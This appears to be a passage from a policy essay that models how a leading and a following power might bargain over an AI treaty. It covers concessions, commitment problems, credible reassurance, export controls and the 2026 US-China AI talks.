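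The United States was the leading power in all four cases, so we cannot tell whether all leading powers behave this way or only those whose legislatures control spending. An authoritarian leading power might find it easier to pay for an arms race and so demand larger concessions. Three of the cases also involve the same rival. The table omits governments that were too confident to negotiate, which makes leading powers look more willing to bargain than they probably are.

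The same offer can also look sincere or cynical depending on how the other side answers. Harding told the delegates at Washington that his country was "Content with what we have", a month after telling the journalist that it was ready to race. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of his negotiators, did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept the American proposal, and expected them to be blamed for refusing. If they had refused, historians might well suspect Hughes, as some suspect Baruch, of making an offer he knew his rivals would reject.

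## Which concessions could be offered, and whether they would be kept

In the base case, the leader wants almost 0.16 more of the disputed influence than a freeze would give it. A treaty cannot transfer influence directly, so the follower has to offer specific concessions, such as inspections, smaller forces or better trade terms. The leader will place less value on any concession the follower could take back after the leader has slowed its build-up.

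### What the follower could offer

In the base case, limits proportional to present capability are the same as the plain freeze, worth 0.55. They let the leader keep more than its rival, but the leader gives up the growth it expects. They are a concession only compared with equal ceilings, which would leave the leader even worse off.

But the leader can gain from the choice of what to measure. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the former White House official Chris McGuire puts the American lead in AI at eight months, but expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. A limit on what models can do would leave the two countries close together, while a limit on computing power in proportion to current chip production would fix a ratio of 50 to 1. Japan's navy resented the 5 to 3 ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty, so it is hard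 to imagine Beijing publicly accepting 50 to 1.

A larger computing allowance would let the leader keep adding chips while the follower's total stayed fixed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would still let states run existing models. Extra chips would therefore bring the leader more income and let it run more copies of the models its armed forces already use, without bringing a dangerous new model closer. The follower could not take the chips back. But it would worry that the leader, with more chips, could resume training faster if the treaty ended.

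Earlier or deeper inspection of the follower is worth most to a leader that fears breakout. In the earlier example, cutting the risk of breakout from 20% to 5% reduced the share the leader needed by about 0.08. Early inspection matters because, as Barnett warns, states that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it starts. Inspectors who arrive early can count the chips and interview the few researchers currently able to advance the frontier of AI. If the follower later expels them, they keep what they learned, although their list of sites will go out of date. The drawback for the follower is exposure, above all at military data centres, which it may refuse to open whatever the leader offers.

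Limits on forces in which the follower is ahead would compensate the leader more directly. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that Washington insists on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific but is open to a deal of some kind, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Fewer Chinese missiles and drones near Taiwan might therefore be worth a lot to him, but Beijing would lose a lot by agreeing to this, because it would shift the regional balance toward Washington.

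How long such a limit lasts depends on how quickly the weapon can be replaced. At the output Ferguson reports, Chinese factories could replace a million scrapped drones in four to seven weeks, if they could all switch to military models. Warships and missile silos take years to replace, so destroying them is a concession that is much harder to reverse.

Trade terms are the easiest concessions to offer and to withdraw. China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons, but has suspended the ban. In November it extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that general licensing rules and a separate ban on sales to American military users remain in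 place. If a leading power halted AI development in return for such a suspension, Beijing could end the suspension by issuing a notice. A shipment of several years' supply of the minerals at signing would be more reliable.

Regional concessions also vary in how quickly they can be reversed. China could break a promise about the Taiwan Strait in a day, but would need months or years to rebuild a base it had dismantled.

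| Concession | Value to the leader | Cost to the follower | Can the follower withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional limits | Keeps the present lead but not its growth | A visibly inferior position | Only by building, which takes time |
| Larger computing allowance | Income and wider use of existing models | Lost markets, and a leader that can resume training faster | No, short of ending the treaty |
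| Early or deep inspection | Less risk of breakout | Exposed secrets and possible targets | Future access, but not what inspectors have learned |
| Limits on its stronger forces | A better regional balance | High where it cares most | Quickly for drones, slowly for ships and silos |
| Trade or regional terms | Supplies, markets or fewer disputes | Lost revenue or leverage | Usually at once |

### Why a good bargain can fall apart

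A generous concession can still be worth little, because the balance of power may change after the treaty is signed. Powell's 2006 article, *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how this can lead two states to fight even though they agree about the odds of winning and would both do better with a settlement. Fearon had described several situations in which states cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, including preventive war and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger. Powell found that a large and rapid shift in power was the common mechanism in all of them.

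Suppose a leader and a follower dispute influence worth 1 a year for ten years. A war would settle the dispute permanently, but each side would lose 1 by fighting. This year the follower has an even chance of winning, so it expects 5 − 1 = 4 from a war. From next year its chance will be only 20%, so it would expect 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 from a war over the remaining nine years, and the leader will have no reason to give it more than that. Even if the leader lets it have everything this year, the follower ends up with only 1.8 in total, so it fights now. Both sides expect 4 from the war, while an even split would have given each of them 5. The leader would promise that split, but the follower knows that the leader will have no reason to keep the promise.

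If the follower's chance of winning were going to fall only to 45%, a war would be worth 3.05 to it after waiting. The leader could add at most 1 this year, and the total of 4.05 would be just enough to keep the peace. So a slow shift threatens peace much less than a fast one, but a confident leader in AI expects a fast one.

The same problem can ruin a treaty even without a war. A treaty that limited drones but not AI research would let the leader keep growing stronger. If its chance of winning a race rose from 85% to 95%, the least it would accept would rise from 0.71 to 0.80, and it could threaten to leave unless the follower made up the difference. The follower, having scrapped its drones, would be less able to refuse.

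A leader that stops growing worries instead that it may lose the advantage that led the follower to offer concessions. Suppose its research teams break up during a long halt and the follower catches up enough that the leader would have only a 60% chance of winning a renewed race. The least the leader will accept is now 0.47, so the follower can cancel every concession, offer 0.47, and still keep the leader in the treaty.

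A leader that foresees this will want more in the early years. If half of the treaty's value to the leader comes before the cancellation, the leader needs about 0.95 of the disputed influence in that period to make up for getting only 0.47 later. If less than about 45% of the value comes early, even all of the disputed influence in the early years would not be enough.

### Concessions that survive

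The follower cannot cancel concessions it has already delivered in full. Destroyed silos, minerals in an American warehouse and a completed count of its chips keep some of their value after the leader's advantage fades. But delivering everything at the start is risky for the follower, because the leader could accept the concessions and continue its build-up.

Matched stages reduce the risk for both sides. In the long-halt example, the leader's minimum share falls by about 0.24. If the halt were divided into ten equal stages, with the follower delivering part of its concession at each one, the leader would lose only about 0.024 in bargaining power per stage. If the follower stopped delivering after three stages, the leader would have lost about 0.07 and could start racing again. Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader shares one discovery for each new one it makes, works on the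 same principle.

Making concessions in stages works well for things that divide easily, such as missiles or chips that each side moves into monitored buildings, but not for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a better way to train models.

The follower's concessions cannot protect it from a leader that keeps growing stronger. The follower needs either limits on the leader's research or some reason to believe that the leader will not exploit its strength. Limits on research make the leader demand more at the start and leave it more vulnerable to the follower cancelling its concessions later, so the leader may prefer to offer reassurance.

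### Promises from a state that may become much stronger

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One way is to send costly signals. These are actions that reveal a government's intentions, or change its incentives, because they have a downside for that government. For example, a president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage America's reputation. Political scientists call this tying one's hands.

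The promise would reassure a rival only if the penalty for breaking it were larger than what even an aggressive American government would gain. A leader with a treaty share of 0.75 that later saw a chance to take everything would gain 0.25, or a quarter of everything the two sides dispute, before any expenses or losses. Its reputation would have to be worth more than that to deter it. If the gain were smaller, embarrassment might be enough. A financial penalty could also be too small, because a sum that looks enormous today could seem trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

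The government's intentions may also change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Standard models of signalling omit this because they assume that each state has fixed preferences, which its rivals try to infer. Even if a promise made in 2026 is sincere, rivals can infer little from it about what a different government would do with far more power in 2036.

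Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions after which the United States would find it difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival, so the rival would not need to trust its intentions. One example might be using hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities. But these guarantees are also weaker when a state has a great deal to gain by escaping them, because it could spend years finding a way around the restriction, and its new AI systems might help. If the United States were certain to be the only state to get such capabilities, Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be difficult and might require technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of policy work.

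They are more hopeful about realistic cases, because a rival would not be certain that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. If the rival gave each of these an even chance, it would see a one-in-eight risk to its survival. A signal that halved only the last of these estimates would cut the risk to one in sixteen, which might be enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance also has to last only until the rival expects to catch up. The leader may need to give more reassurance to obtain large concessions, since a follower could feel safe from destruction and still expect the leader to reopen the terms.

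### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, argues for agreeing early on how to share power. Each side has a reason to insure itself against losing while nobody knows who will come out ahead, but the winner no longer has that reason once it knows it has won.

The two sides could keep racing but agree that the winner will leave the loser a quarter of the influence. With the square-root preferences from earlier, a government with an even chance of winning much prefers this to an all-or-nothing race. A favourite would still agree if it thought its chance of winning was below about 79%. At 85%, it would guarantee the loser no more than about 12% of the influence, and at 99%, almost none. A risk-neutral leader would offer nothing if it thought its chance was above 50%.

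An early deal therefore makes sense when the contest is even, but Washington may already feel too far ahead to need much insurance against losing. The winner would also have to keep its word after winning, and Patell and Guest consider this kind of promise the hardest to make credible.

Barnett gives a different reason for haste, which applies however confident the leader is: governments could lose the ability to enforce a treaty. Today a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. But chips could spread to more places, or developers could learn to train a model across many small sites.

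Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of the reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,100 in two years. At the faster rate it would need about three, too few for inspectors to find. How soon a treaty is needed therefore depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

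A dangerous model would be even harder to control once somebody had trained it. It could run on a few chips, and its files might take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett classes the training of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, along with continued progress in training methods. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is easier to reverse, because the government can change its mind. A leader that had built a model able to automate AI research therefore could not offer a credible promise to give it up as a concession, because the follower would have no way to check that every copy was gone.

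Barnett cannot tell when this window will close and recommends acting early with measures that he thinks would cost little now. He works at the same institute as Scher and shares its view of the danger. But his recommendation does not depend on that view, because slowing or steering AI development would require much the same monitoring as stopping it.

### The talks of 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. AI became part of a wider trade negotiation. China's Commerce Ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first AI dialogue in September as part of their economic talks in New York, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Discussing AI and trade together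 makes it easier to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

The results so far show little sign of limits on AI being exchanged for gains in trade. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* lists the September agreements, which included the AI dialogue and incident channel, a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts, and a longer trade truce. None of these terms exchanged one for the other. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI, or which operations count as major.

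It is unclear whether the next exchange took place, as no public account of it seems to have appeared by early December. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced in September that it would happen in November. A Chinese media account, republished in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the two sides to discuss how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring in other countries. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November.

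Even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said the two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. McGuire thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship can support.

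### Export controls as a bargaining chip

Beijing wants relief from export controls more than anything else Washington could offer in AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". The United States could offer that relief in return for inspections or limits on forces.

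Selling China more chips in exchange for concessions would be risky, because the sales could not be reversed, while China could withdraw most of what it gave in return. If the sales cut the leader's chance of winning from 85% to 80%, the least the leader could demand in later talks would fall by almost 0.05, even if China delivered nothing.

China may also value some of the relief less than Washington assumes. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent told CNBC that they have ordered few because China is trying to develop its own chips, The Straits Times reports. China would probably concede more for access to better chips, or to rented computing power abroad. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on remote access.

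A promise not to add new controls would be safer to offer. The United States would give up only the extra lead that those controls might have brought, and it could withdraw the promise as quickly as China could end its suspension of the mineral ban. Two promises that can be withdrawn at short notice work quite well together, because each side keeps renewing its own only while the other does the same. Glaser notes that the mineral suspension expires at about the same time as the tariff truce, which runs until 10 January. This arrangement can sustain small exchanges but not a long halt in AI development, because a leader that had stopped for several years could not restore its position by reimposing a rule.

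### Bargain now or apply pressure first

Before the Beijing summit, McGuire argued that Washington should tighten export controls as far as possible and keep them out of the AI talks. He thinks China treats talks about AI safety as a way to get technology, and cites its complaints about chip controls at the 2024 talks. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A government that believes this will be reluctant to make concessions to a leading power.

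In McGuire's view, China will not accept real limits as long as it thinks it can catch up. Closing the loopholes in export controls could widen the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. Beijing might then welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would be more likely to comply because it would fear detection and reprisal. He rejects loosening controls because that would rely on China's goodwill. He also rejects waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, since the plan would depend on a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements of this kind in 1963, months after that crisis.

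The model supports part of his case. Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 85% and Beijing puts it at 50%. In the base case, that disagreement rules out any deal. If tighter controls moved the estimates to 95% and 80%, Washington would want a share of at least 0.80 and Beijing would concede up to 0.91. The controls would make a treaty possible by bringing the two estimates closer together.

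But the United States would then require almost 0.10 more in concessions before signing. McGuire expects a treaty with only modest limits on the United States, and such a treaty would leave much of the shared danger in place. Pressure could also fail to change Beijing's estimate. If Chinese officials believed that the controls were speeding up their own chip industry, their estimate might stay at 50% while Washington's rose, and the disagreement would get worse. If the pressure worked as McGuire hopes, China would come to see American AI as a profound threat to its security. Patell and Guest fear that this belief could lead to preventive action, and it would also make China less willing to trust American promises.

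The case for immediate bargaining depends on starting with small concessions. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China may want to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. In AI, the United States might license exports of a limited number of older chips to China if China let inspectors record where the chips went, and grant more licences each time the records proved accurate. Both sides would learn whether monitoring works, and neither would be much worse off if the experiment failed.

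McGuire would object that this still helps China catch up, and that Beijing might take the early benefits and refuse anything harder. Keeping each exchange small limits the damage but does not remove the objection. Washington could also start testing inspections while keeping its present controls, but it would eventually need to offer Beijing something in return.

No public evidence suggests that Washington is ready to offer much. Bessent called American AI laboratories' lead "our shield" in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). A government that sees its lead as protection will want concessions that make it safer, such as verified limits on Chinese cyberweapons, and may care much less about concessions on soybeans.

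### Getting approval at home

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, as Nixon did with the Interim Agreement of 1972. Congress approved it but, at the urging of Senator Henry Jackson, asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The United States had more warheads, but that did not satisfy senators who could see that the Soviet Union had more launchers. An AI treaty would probably need to offer the United States a valuable gain that senators could easily see.

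The president can take some steps alone, such as holding talks and changing export licences, but a successor can reverse them just as easily. Trump has about two years left in office, so China would discount an executive promise to leave chip controls unchanged, much as the United States discounts a two-month suspension of a mineral ban.

The administration is also divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and Bessent had publicly criticized Commerce over a company suspected of links to chip smuggling. Internal disagreement has slowed even a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which should be much easier to agree on than limits on AI.

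The Republicans' losses in the November elections could help or hurt a treaty. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. But a member of Congress who fears AI may still oppose selling chips to China in exchange for a treaty. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also think the changing politics in Washington could strain the détente.

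Xi faces fewer formal obstacles, since the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies China's treaties and is unlikely to refuse one he wants. He would still have to justify an inferior position to the party and the armed forces. He would also hesitate to give up anything important before the United States had ratified the treaty, which might not happen. The Senate never voted on the second SALT treaty, which President Carter signed in 1979. Senators, however, would find a treaty easier to support if China had already made concessions. The two governments could begin with a small first stage that doesn't require ratification, such as a trial inspection of one data centre in each country, to give the Senate some evidence before it voted.
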